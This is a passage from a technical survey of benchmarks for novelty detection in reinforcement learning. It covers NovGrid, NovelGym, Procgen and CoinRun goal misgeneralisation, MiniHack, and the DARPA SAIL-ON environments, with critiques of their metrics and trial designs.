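Balloch's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), used NovGrid for a much larger experiment. He compared plain PPO with ten versions that each added an exploration method, such as random noise in the network's weights or a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. He tested them on four NovGrid novelties and on a simulated walking robot whose thigh suddenly became longer.

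Balloch's thesis is about adaptation, but its results are also relevant to detection because they show how the choice of exploration method affects what an agent finds. When lava became safe and opened up a shorter route, some agents never discovered it. One curiosity method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, performed below average across the tasks. It rewards the agent for finding state changes that result from its own actions, and Balloch suggests that this may steer the agent away from novelties it did not cause. Agents generally adapted fastest with methods that added randomness or deliberately varied their experience, though randomness alone was less useful for finding the safe lava.

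His results for the safe lava also show how an adaptation metric can mislead. Adaptive efficiency in these experiments is the number of steps an agent needs to reach 95% of its maximum performance in the changed world. Six of the eleven agents tied for the best score, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. Two of the six used exploration methods that, according to Balloch, did not consistently find the shortcut. The likely explanation is that an agent that ignores the safe lava keeps its old route and reward, so it counts as having adapted almost immediately. A low number could therefore mean either that the agent quickly found the shortcut or that it did not notice the change.

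The thesis's numbers are also hard to compare with those in the original NovGrid paper. In the thesis, plain PPO took about 1.5 million steps to adapt to the key change, five times as long as the 2022 baseline. But it had trained for 5 million steps beforehand instead of 500,000, and the two experiments judged convergence separately. The thesis also redefines resilience as the agent's best performance before the novelty minus its performance afterwards without adaptation. If an agent earns 0.9 before the keys switch and 0.05 just after, and a random agent earns nothing, its resilience is 0.05 by the original definition, where higher is better, and 0.85 by the thesis's, where lower is better.

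The thesis also describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns symbolic rules for how its world works, such as how a key opens a door, and uses them to detect novelty. After the key change, WorldCloner recovered faster than PPO but more slowly than Dreamer, which learns a neural network model of its world. When lava became safe, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut.

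Balloch also acknowledges several limits of NovGrid. It covers only sudden changes, so it can't represent a sensor that drifts gradually. It involves one agent at a time and has no numerical measure of how different the old and new worlds are.

### NovelGym

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *NovelGym* to work equally well for planners, learners, and hybrids of the two. They describe a world by its grid, its entities, the recipes for making one thing from another, the available actions, the transition function, and the cost of each action. A novelty comes from a transformation, ν: E → E′, that changes one or more of these. Transformations can be combined, so a tester could surround the trees with fences and also set the crafting table on fire.

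The paper treats novelty as relative to an agent, so a transformation may or may not produce a novelty. Flipping the layout of the room is a novelty for an agent that has memorised where things are, but it may not be one for an agent that navigates by measuring the distance to nearby objects.

A configuration file describes the normal world, and a second, smaller file describes the novelty. Settings in the second file override those in the first. If the novelty needs new behavior, the tester also writes a Python module for it. Goel and colleagues include twelve transformations, of which only two need no new code. One divides the grid into two rooms, and the other requires the agent to stand one tile away from a trader. The rest include making the traders wander and replacing the usual way of getting logs with a magic portal that exchanges treasure for logs.

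Their experiments used a simplified pogo stick task with thirteen steps, five of the transformations, and ten random seeds for each agent. The hybrid agent, RAPid-Learn, plans from a written description of the normal world. If an action in the plan fails, the agent uses PPO to learn how to reach a state from which it can resume planning. The other agent, a PPO learner, trained for 4 million steps in the normal world, then continued training in the new one. The researchers tested both agents with and without a curiosity bonus. They measured success before and after the novelty, the immediate drop in success, the time to adapt, and the change in the number of steps needed for the task. The table shows the mean time to adapt, in steps.

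| Novelty | Hybrid | Hybrid with curiosity | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trader needs one tile of distance | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |
| Chest holds all the ingredients | – | – | 24,000 | 24,000 |

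The hybrids adapted faster to the axe, trader and fence, but plain PPO took about half as long as they did to adapt to the fire. This result contradicts the paper's discussion, which says that the hybrids adapted faster to every novelty. Some of the hybrids' advantage on the other three presumably comes from the correct description of the normal world that they were given at the start.

The chest reveals the most about detection. It gives the agent everything it needs for the pogo stick, but the agent's old plan still works. The hybrid detects a novelty only when an action fails, so it never tried to adapt. Goel and colleagues conclude that the chest is not a novelty for this agent and leave its entries blank. That seems wrong by their own definition, since the agent had never encountered the chest and could not have worked out what it did. Calling the chest a missed novelty would be more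 accurate, and leaving out the result hides the main weakness of a detector that responds only to failure.

PPO's 24,000 training steps for the chest don't measure how fast it adapted either. Its success rate never fell, so the researchers trained it for a fixed period. Afterward it finished only about three steps sooner than before, even though the chest can replace most of a thirteen-step recipe.

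NovelGym has no metric for alarms. Like NovGrid, it provides the injection but leaves the scoring of detection to the tester.

### What gridworlds can and cannot test

The main advantage of a gridworld is the control it gives the tester. One edit can change which key opens a door and leave everything else alone, so the tester knows exactly which change should trigger an alarm. The tester can also run the same trial with and without the change and compare the alarms. In a larger simulation, it is harder to be sure that changing one rule has not affected something else.

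A tester can also work out exact solutions to small worlds, which is how NovGrid can label a novelty as a barrier, shortcut or delta. The tester can then calculate the earliest step at which an agent on its usual route could notice the change, and a fair measure of detection delay could start from that step. Gridworlds also need little compute, which matters when a single comparison involves eleven agents, several novelties, and millions of training steps for each run.

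The biggest problem is that the observations can reveal the novelty. A camera image of an unfamiliar tool is still made of ordinary pixels, but a gridworld often gives each kind of object its own number or its own place in a list. For example, NovelGym's agents received an observation of 250 numbers, which included empty places for two objects that might appear after the novelty. Goel and colleagues say they added these for convenience. If those places are always zero during training, a detector could report a novelty whenever one of them is nonzero. If the observation instead grew when a new object appeared, the change in length would reveal the novelty.

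Novelties that affect only the rules, such as a change in which key opens the door, avoid this problem. DoorKeyChange is therefore a better test of detection than DoorLockToggle, at least if the agent can see whether a door is locked. Testers who want to include new objects could fill the spare places with harmless items during training, so that a non-zero value no longer indicates novelty.

Gridworlds may also be too simple and regular. In the 6×6 key world, a fixed layout would allow at most tens of thousands of combinations of the agent's position and direction, the keys' positions, and the door's state. The baseline agent trained for 500,000 steps, so a detector could come close to memorising every transition the agent normally meets. Because standard MiniGrid worlds are deterministic, a single unexpected result would then prove that something had changed. Such a detector needs no carefully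 chosen threshold, and its success would be weak evidence that it could handle a noisy sensor or a world too large to memorise.

The sample novelties are also public, so a developer can prepare an agent for them, deliberately or not. But they are easy to replace in a gridworld. A tester can write a new NovGrid wrapper or NovelGym configuration file and keep it private until the agent is finished.

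## Using procedurally generated games: Procgen, NetHack and MiniHack

A detector can't memorise a game that builds a new level for every episode, as it might memorise a small gridworld. In procedural generation, a program generates each level from a random seed, a number that determines all of the program's random choices. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed nearly always gives a different one. A tester can therefore make as many levels as the test needs and hold some back from training.

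Held-back levels should not be used as novelties, because a new level from the same program is normal variation that the agent is supposed to handle. Suppose the key world had new walls in every episode. The novelty would still be the switch from the yellow key to the blue key, and an alarm on an unfamiliar layout where the yellow key still works would usually be a false positive.

### Procgen and its generalisation gap

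*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen arcade-style games designed to test how well agents cope with unseen levels. Each game's program sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. The agent sees a 64×64 colour image and picks one of 15 actions. Every game has an easy and a hard setting.

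Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy setting, and testing on each game's full range of levels. The generalisation gap is the agent's average return (total reward per episode) on the training levels minus its average on unseen ones. Their agents did much better on the training levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

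The gap measures how well the agent's skill carries over to more levels of the same kind. It is not a detection score, because the game hasn't changed and the agent doesn't report anything. A tester can still use it to anticipate false positives. If an agent struggles on normal unseen levels, a detector that relies on the agent's uncertainty will probably flag those levels as novel.

A generalization gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the return from random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this for eight games. In Heist, agents earned 2.88 on unseen levels and random play earned 3.15, a difference well within the noise. Longer training raised the agents' return on the training levels but not on the unseen ones, so nothing they learned carried over.

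In Miner, the trained network's score on unseen levels depended on how its actions were selected. Sampling from its action probabilities scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, less than random play. Because the two rules produce different behavior, a tester should settle on one before collecting normal data for a detector.

Keshari's results also raise a problem for detectors that use the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability across actions. Many of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game, and 32% to 66% of the entropy came from actions with identical effects. An agent can therefore look uncertain when it is only dividing its probability between two ways of moving left. Most of these agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of what Cobbe and colleagues recommend for the easy setting,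 so the numbers may differ for better-trained agents.

### Which levels count as normal

Some researchers do treat unseen Procgen levels as out-of-distribution. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested an agent that learns a model of its environment and a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. The agent can estimate a state's value directly with the value function, or it can use the model to predict a few steps ahead and add the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the last predicted state. These estimates should agree where the agent has learned accurately, so the standard deviation across them serves as an uncertainty score.

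On five Procgen games, the score was low on training levels and higher on unseen ones. The score on unseen levels fell as the number of training levels grew, even though the program that generated those levels stayed the same. The score therefore reflected how much of the game the agent had learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe the training and test levels in Procgen's standard split as coming from the same distribution, and they changed the games to create a real distribution shift. The two papers do not really disagree about the facts, since this one compares a new level with the generator and the other compares it with the training levels.

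| Level used in the test | Compared with the training levels | Compared with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| One of the training levels | Normal | Normal |
| A fresh level with the same settings | Novel | Normal |
| A level from the hard setting, after training on easy | Novel | Novel, though the easy setting might have produced a few of these levels |
| A level with an object where the generator never put it | Novel | Novel |

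The levels used to set a detector's threshold can determine whether it passes. Suppose a tester sets the threshold so that 1% of training levels trigger an alarm, but the detector then raises an alarm on 10% of new normal levels. If the agent plays 50 new normal levels before the novelty begins, the chance of no false alarm is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would be about 61%.

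The generator is a better reference for a novelty test than the training levels, following the earlier advice to count the injected change as the novelty. Testers should then set the threshold on fresh levels that neither the agent nor the detector trained on, and use another batch of fresh levels for the normal part of the trial. Comparing with the training levels still helps show how well prepared an agent is. In Filos and colleagues' experiment, lower uncertainty was associated with better performance on unseen levels.

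### The moved coin in CoinRun

The most revealing study of this kind of change used the Procgen game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

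Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

Success rates don't show this clearly, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards.

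A detector would have had to detect a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. The coin, platforms and enemies all look as they did in training, and the coin takes up only a few pixels. The first evidence appears when the coin comes into view away from the end wall. The next appears when the agent reaches the wall and finds no coin and no reward, but by then it has already made its mistake.

The agent's own value estimates would not have helped with detection. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference.

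Another of their experiments would be even harder for a detector that looks at one object at a time. They adapted Heist into a maze where the agent uses keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Only the ratio of keys to chests was new, so a detector would have had to count both to notice the change.

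A monitor that checks only for erratic behaviour could also miss novelty. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in generated mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes they had never seen. A simple ranking for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents can evidently have consistent preferences in situations their training didn't cover.

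Small changes to training can also make a moved coin no longer novel. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins elsewhere. To an agent trained with random placement in 2% of levels, a coin in the middle of a level would be rare but not new. Switching to random placement in every level would still change the generator, but a detector could recognize the change only from how often such coins appeared.

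### Detectors that ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether detectors could help the CoinRun agent get the coin. They trained an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the original agent's detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the action for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin at a given rate of asking the expert for help.

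Five of the detectors used the agent's action probabilities, for example by requesting help when their entropy was high. With each of the five, the agent got more coins than it did alone. But the requests mostly came when the agent had reached the far right wall, and rarely when it met the coin.

The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map normal observations close to a central point and uses distance from that point as the anomaly score. It did better, especially when its input was the agent's internal features (the numbers the agent's network computes from an image) instead of the raw image. But asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five action-based detectors.

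Asking at random can beat a detector here because the score measures how useful the help was rather than how well the agent detected novelty. If the coin is 40 steps into a level and the agent asks on a random 10% of steps, the expert will choose about four actions before the agent reaches it. A detector that triggers only at the end wall brings help too late.

The thresholds provide more direct evidence about the action-based detectors. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold to trigger requests on a chosen share of steps in normal levels, such as 20%. In the changed levels, that threshold triggered requests on very nearly 20% of steps, and other settings also gave nearly the same rate in both kinds of level. A detector that raises alarms equally often before and after a change at every threshold has an AUROC of about 0.5. Trinh and colleagues don't make this calculation, and many steps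 in the changed levels contain no evidence of the change, but the matching rates suggest that a single step's score was almost useless for telling the two kinds of level apart.

To gauge what was possible, they then trained two more programs directly on the changed levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the detectors. The program that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

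Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, which fits the earlier finding about its value estimates. Training had given the agent no reason to distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end". A detector built on an agent's own features may miss what the agent has learned to ignore, so a benchmark should also include detectors that work from the raw observations.

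### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended this work into a benchmark called YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control"). It has 19 environments: 11 from Procgen, three from MiniGrid, and five from CLIPort, a simulated robot arm. In the Procgen games, a novice agent trains on the easy setting and is tested on the hard one. The benchmark includes CoinRun, but with harder levels instead of a moved coin.

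At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The policy must be chosen without access to the expert or the test levels. Each step where the expert acts incurs a penalty of α × R̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α ranges from 0 to 1. For example, an expert that earns 10 points in 50 steps has an R̄ of 0.2. With α at 0.5, each step of help lowers the score by 0.1, so an agent that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help scores 8, and one that lets the expert act on all 50 steps scores 5. The final score is the area under the curve of average return against α.

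Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than 3. Asking at random again did surprisingly well. Methods based on the novice's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

I would be cautious about that last comparison. Deep SVDD gives unfamiliar observations a larger distance from the centre, but an appendix to the paper describes the agent handing over control when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. This may only be a mistake in the text, but if the code did the same, the agent would have asked for help in the most familiar situations.

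The benchmark is useful for studying how to use an uncertainty score, but it does not test novelty detection. The hard setting applies from the first step, so there is no onset to detect and no normal period in which to count false positives. A request is never right or wrong in itself, because the novice may handle some hard levels well. On those levels, a policy that leaves the novice in control will score better than one that correctly reports a change.

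The procedure for choosing thresholds also uses information that would be unavailable in a novelty test. Danesh and colleagues built a weakened novice to imitate the problems the real one would have in testing, and they needed to know roughly how badly the real novice would do on the test levels. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which covers language-model agents, comes closer to scoring the requests themselves by combining their precision and recall.

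### NetHack and events that are rare but normal

NetHack is a much larger game. The player descends through more than 50 generated dungeon levels to fetch an amulet, then has to escape. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made it available for reinforcement learning. According to *Dungeons and Data* (2022), the game has hundreds of entities with different dynamics, and the agent sees only part of the world. *BALROG* (2024) notes that a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Chance also affects the results of actions, such as attacks on monsters.

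In a procedurally generated game, an agent can train for a long time without encountering every normal event. Suppose, for illustration, that NetHack had 1,000 kinds of rare event, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any game. After 20,000 training games, the chance that the agent had never encountered a particular kind would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so about 135 kinds would still be new to it. A detector that flagged every event the agent had not seen would have a 74% chance of at least one false positive in the next 100 normal games.

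More training helps only slowly, but a lasting novelty usually recurs. The probability that any particular one of these events would happen by chance in three of the next ten games is about 1 in 8 billion. A detector could therefore record an unfamiliar event and wait for it to recur before raising an alarm. This would avoid most of the false positives but would lengthen the detection delay.

The agent's skill also complicates testing. An agent that usually dies near the top of the dungeon has never seen the deeper levels, so in an unusually good game it will meet unfamiliar monsters and terrain even though the game itself has not changed. A tester could reduce this problem by ending every game at a fixed depth that the agent often reached in training.

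### Writing a novelty in MiniHack

MiniHack avoids much of this difficulty by letting researchers build small tasks from NetHack's parts. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) presents it as a way to study specific questions that are hard to isolate in the full game. MiniHack uses NetHack's own level-description language, whose files are called des-files. These are readable text files that specify a level's layout, monsters, objects and terrain (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). NetHack's compiler turns each file into a level, which MiniHack makes available to the agent.

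A file can fix a detail or set it at random. One published example shuffles lava, water and ice to choose a river's terrain. The lines below adapt this, as an illustration, to a room with a river down the middle. The river stops before the far wall, so the agent can walk around it.

```
$river = TERRAIN:{'W','I'}
SHUFFLE: $river
TERRAIN: line (10,0),(10,6), $river[0]
```

The first line lists water and ice, the second shuffles the list, and the third draws the river with whichever came first. The agent trains on levels from this file. To create the novelty, the tester copies the file and changes only the first line, adding lava:

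```
$river = TERRAIN:{'L','W','I'}
```

A trial might consist of 50 instances from the original file followed by 50 from the altered one, all with fresh seeds, so that the onset is instance 51. Only a third of the new rivers are lava, so there is a 13% chance that the first five instances from the altered file contain none. The tester should either record the first instance in which lava comes into the agent's view or use a list containing only lava, so that every instance from the altered file contains the novelty.

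If the agent had never seen lava, a detector could recognize the novelty from the unfamiliar tile, as it can with new objects in a gridworld. The training file could therefore include small pools of lava in the corners of the room, so that lava is familiar and only a river of it is new. The coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is similarly a familiar object in a new place.

Altered and unaltered levels generated from the same seed may differ in more than the intended change. Shuffling three items, for example, may use more random numbers than shuffling two, which would change everything the program generates afterwards. Putting the altered lines at the end of the file should limit these unintended differences.

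A des-file describes what a level contains, not the rules of NetHack. It can replace water with lava, but making lava harmless would require changing the game itself or using a wrapper like NovGrid's.

Neither NetHack nor MiniHack appears to have a standard protocol for novelty detection. *CORA* (2021), a benchmark for continual learning, uses a sequence of MiniHack tasks and notes that changes between them are harder to detect than changes between Procgen games because the tasks share artwork. However, it measures learning and forgetting, not whether a detector flags the changes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) tested its detectors on MiniGrid, Atari games and the DeepMind Control physics tasks. Anyone who tests a detector on MiniHack today has to design the whole trial, and should publish both level files and all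 the seeds so that others can repeat it.

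## Using the DARPA SAIL-ON environments: Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and VizDoom

Testers who don't want to design a whole trial can start with the environments that research teams built for SAIL-ON. These came with novelties and a common trial format, and they range from a board game to a first-person shooter. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) presents the best documented of them, an Angry Birds testbed. Many of the agents that ran in these environments were planners or hand-written programs, so their detection scores are a poor guide to how a reinforcement learning agent would perform.

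### What the program set out to do

According to Holder and colleagues, DARPA wanted principles for measuring and describing novelty, agents that act well when it occurs, and demonstrations in several domains. DARPA's program page, *SAIL-ON*, lists changing weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprise actions among the conditions that troops face and AI systems handle badly. Baker reports in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* that work began in November 2019. The six evaluation teams built the environments and tested the ten design teams' agents in them. One of the six, a partnership between the University of Southern California (USC) and Purdue University, started with $1.2 million.

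The program held three major evaluations, each with more domains and more types of novelty than the last. In the plan that Chadwick and colleagues reproduce, the first phase covered only new objects. The second added other agents, their actions, relations and interactions, and the third added the rest of the hierarchy's eight types. By the end, every agent had to cope with all eight types in three domains and in a military simulation, and to characterise each novelty in a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on.

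Each evaluation team wrote a novelty generator, a program that produces altered versions of an environment. Testers today can often get the environment and an example generator, but not always the novelties used in the official evaluations.

### Monopoly

GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments) simulates the US version of Monopoly. Four players roll two dice, move around 40 squares, buy properties and charge each other rent. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and can build houses and hotels on them, which raises the rent steeply. The last player who isn't bankrupt wins.

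In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the version of the Monopoly environment they demonstrated at a machine learning conference in 2020. An agent works from game data and the simulator's logs rather than an image of the board. The novelty generator is separate from the simulator and changes the game at the start of every game instance after the novelty's onset. It can make the same change each time or draw the change from a fixed distribution, for example by giving each game three, four or five dice with equal probability.

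The generator supports hundreds of novelties. Three examples show how differently they can affect play:

- **Boardwalk changes colour.** Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, normally form a pair. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each becomes a group of one, and its owner can start building immediately. If both turn lime green, the best strategy stays the same.
- **Extra dice.** With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next turn, by rolling two ones. With three dice the chance is zero. Colour monopolies therefore earn less, while owning all four railroads remains valuable.
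- **Longer tax squares.** Each of the two tax squares stretches over five squares, so a player may have to pay $200 several times in one trip around the board.

The two versions of the Boardwalk change would make a useful pair of tests. A detector that compares colours with a stored list would flag both versions, but one that monitors the agent's win rate should miss the version in which both properties change colour together.

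In another colour change, Kejriwal and Thomas turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Most games then went on indefinitely, because two players would each own one of the pair and neither would give it up. A tester can prevent this by limiting the number of turns, but the limit should also apply before the novelty is introduced. Otherwise it would be a second change to the rules, and Baker lists a 100-turn limit among the possible Monopoly novelties.

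*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that detects such changes. Its planner looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position by adding up the agent's assets, the rent it expects to gain or lose in the short and long term, and its prospects of completing a monopoly. The agent stores the values it expects for rents, dice and other attributes of the game, and reports a novelty when an observed value differs. It reads some values directly from the game data, but can observe others only after an action, such as selling a property and seeing how much money comes back.

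The agent detects loaded dice by keeping a running estimate of how often each face comes up, but the evidence can take many rolls to accumulate. Suppose a die starts to show a six a third of the time, with the other faces equally likely. Even a detector given those exact probabilities would need about 84 rolls, on average, before the evidence favoured the loaded die over a fair one by 1,000 to 1. If the six came up a fifth of the time, the detector would need about 1,800 rolls.

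Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent led its competitors on most measures, though its scores varied greatly with the type and difficulty of the novelty. Before any novelty was introduced, it won 76% of games against three simple opponents, while the next best team's agent won 64%.

GNOME's data can reveal a novelty before any player moves, just as a gridworld's object list can, for example by including a colour name that never appeared in training. Kejriwal and Thomas asked teams not to exploit such cues and acknowledge that the evaluation relied on good faith. Outside a program like SAIL-ON, a tester should remove the cues or at least run a simple script that looks only for new names, to see how many novelties it detects.

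The simulator is public on GitHub, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's home page, *Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments*. Kejriwal and Thomas report that the public code includes an example generator. They kept the generator used in the evaluations private, along with most of its 45 to 50 novelties. Outside researchers can therefore use the same game but can't exactly repeat the official tests.

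Monopoly trials can also be slow. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' evaluation used 100 games per trial and allowed up to three hours per game, so a single trial could take up to 300 hours. Because luck plays a large part in the game, one trial per novelty would not be enough.

### Minecraft

PolyCraft is a modified version of Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build things in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The agent must make a pogo stick from the available resources, which is also the goal in two of the NovelGridworlds tasks. The novelties in those gridworlds, such as fences around the trees or a rule that only an axe can cut down trees, would also suit PolyCraft.

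Gamage and colleagues describe NovelCraft, a related benchmark, as a dataset for novelty detection and adaptation, with published agent results only for object novelties. Testers can use a dataset to compare detectors without training a new agent, but they need the live environment to measure how soon another agent would encounter the novelty.

PolyCraft's third dimension makes observations more realistic, but they take more compute to produce and learn from. Testing whether a detector can notice a changed recipe takes much less compute in a gridworld. PolyCraft is a better choice when the detector has to recognise an unfamiliar object from different angles and distances.

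A tester interested in other kinds of novelty, such as changes in how objects interact, would have to build the changes and establish baseline scores.

### CartPole in three dimensions

The SAIL-ON version of CartPole lets the cart move across a surface instead of along a line. The agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart forward, backward, left or right. The agent therefore needs the usual CartPole measurements in both horizontal directions.

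CartPole suits novelties that a tester can express as a number, such as stronger gravity, a longer pole or a steady sideways force. The tester can increase the number gradually to find the smallest change that a detector picks up. Boult and colleagues' dissimilarity measure, described earlier, would put these changes on a common scale.

Boult and Holder (2022) used the three-dimensional version to study several types of novelty with a control program called the WOW-agent. They stress that a detector has to separate the effects of a novelty from the variation in normal episodes. The W stands for Weibull, a probability distribution often used for extreme values. It can help set a detection threshold by estimating how large the detector's biggest errors are likely to be when nothing has changed.

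A skilled agent can make some of these novelties harder to detect. In CartPole, the torque from gravity is proportional to the sine of the pole's angle, so a given change in gravity has only about a tenth as much effect on a pole leaning by 1° as on one leaning by 10°. An agent that holds the pole nearly upright therefore produces little evidence of the change. Testers should use the same policy for every detector they compare, and could start some episodes with the pole at a wider angle.

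Gamage and colleagues cite a public Washington State University GitHub repository as the source of the code. SAIL-ON has finished and DARPA no longer maintains its program page, so a tester should check that the code runs with current software before planning a study around it. The simulation is small, so a tester who can't run the original could probably rewrite it.

### VizDoom and generated novelties

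VizDoom turns the first-person shooter Doom into an environment for testing AI agents. The agent sees only part of its surroundings at a time, so it may have to turn around or enter another room to see what has changed. This makes VizDoom a reasonable choice for testing whether an agent's movements help it find a novelty.

A tester could make an enemy move faster, replace a wall with a door, or stop a medical kit from restoring health. The agent can see the change in speed as soon as the enemy moves, and can see the door when it comes into view. The medical kit looks the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only by picking one up when injured.

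*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) used VizDoom and Monopoly to test a more systematic way of inventing novelties. The method builds on the formal environment edits of Molineaux and colleagues. A person who knows the domain and can program works with a novelty generator in a six-step process, which is meant to save time and make the choice of novelties depend less on human imagination. The resulting novelties challenged agents in both environments. The generator is public on GitHub.

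A novelty that challenges an agent isn't necessarily a good test of detection, though. A change that makes every game unwinnable is easy to notice from the results alone. A detection test also needs changes that improve the agent's performance or don't affect it, so anyone using this generator should keep more than just the most damaging suggestions.

Using the generator also requires programming, since its process calls for someone with developer skills. Training may take even more effort. An agent that plays Doom from screen images has to learn to interpret them as well as to act, while a CartPole agent receives a short list of measurements and doesn't need to process images.

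### The military simulation

The program's final domain was a military simulation. Chadwick and colleagues describe SOLVE, a system that the research company CUBRC developed to run a series of battles called a campaign. SOLVE can randomize the positions of ships, aircraft or other units in every battle, and introduce a novelty after a chosen number of battles. The configuration keeps this random variation separate from the novelty, so the tester knows which differences are normal.

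In the earlier fighter-jet example, an agent that doesn't notice the missiles' longer range keeps sending aircraft on the old route and loses them. The proposed scoring gives one point for destroying the target and half a point for aborting the mission, so an agent gets some credit for recognising danger even if it can't complete its task.

SOLVE relies on two military simulators, AFSIM and OneSAF, so most outside researchers will probably get more use from copying its design than from running it.

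### Angry Birds and NovPhy

Science Birds is an open-source research clone of Angry Birds. The player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, which may be protected by blocks and platforms. An agent can request a colour screenshot, a list of objects, or both, at any time. The list gives each object's outline and colours but not its mass or friction. The agent chooses only where to release the bird and can't steer it afterwards. A level therefore involves very few decisions, although a detector can observe everything that happens after each shot.

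NovPhy adds a set of physical problems to this game. Gamage and colleagues took five scenarios from an earlier test of physical reasoning:

- **Single force:** the bird destroys its target with one impact.
- **Multiple forces:** the target needs several impacts.
- **Rolling:** a round object has to roll along a surface to the target.
- **Falling:** an object has to drop onto the target.
- **Sliding:** an object that isn't round has to slide to the target.

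Gamage and colleagues created one novelty for each of the eight SAIL-ON types and applied each novelty to all five scenarios, giving 40 combinations. In the rolling scenario, for example, a new fan might blow a ball further, or inverted gravity might make it roll up a ramp. Each combination has a hand-made template for the novel task and another for a matching normal task. A generator moves the objects and adds distractions while keeping the task solvable. They supply 350 tasks per template, along with the generator for making more.

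This design lets a tester average results over the five scenarios to see how well an agent handles a particular novelty, or over the eight novelties to see how well it handles a particular scenario. If an agent fails with inverted gravity in every scenario, the novelty is the likely cause. If it fails with nearly every novelty in one scenario, it may lack the basic skill that scenario requires.

Gamage and colleagues also designed the novel tasks so that every solution involves the changed element and the solution to the normal task no longer works. An agent therefore can't ignore the novelty and appear to have adapted, as it could with the safe lava in NovGrid. But this makes detection too easy, as they acknowledge, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. They suggest separate detection trials in which the old solution still works, but did not include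 any.

#### The agents and their detectors

The study tested eleven agents:

- **Three hand-written programs.** Datalab chooses among six strategies, Eagle's Wing chooses among five, and Pig Shooter always aims at a pig. All three had competed in an Angry Birds competition for AI agents.
- **Six deep reinforcement learning agents.** Three used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. The other three, called Relational, added a module for relations between objects. Each type came in an offline version that stopped learning before the test, an online version that continued, and an "Adapt" version that used an additional component called NAPPING to adjust to novelties.
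- **Naive Adapt.** It begins as Pig Shooter. When told of a novelty, it tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works.
- **A random agent.** It releases the bird from random positions.

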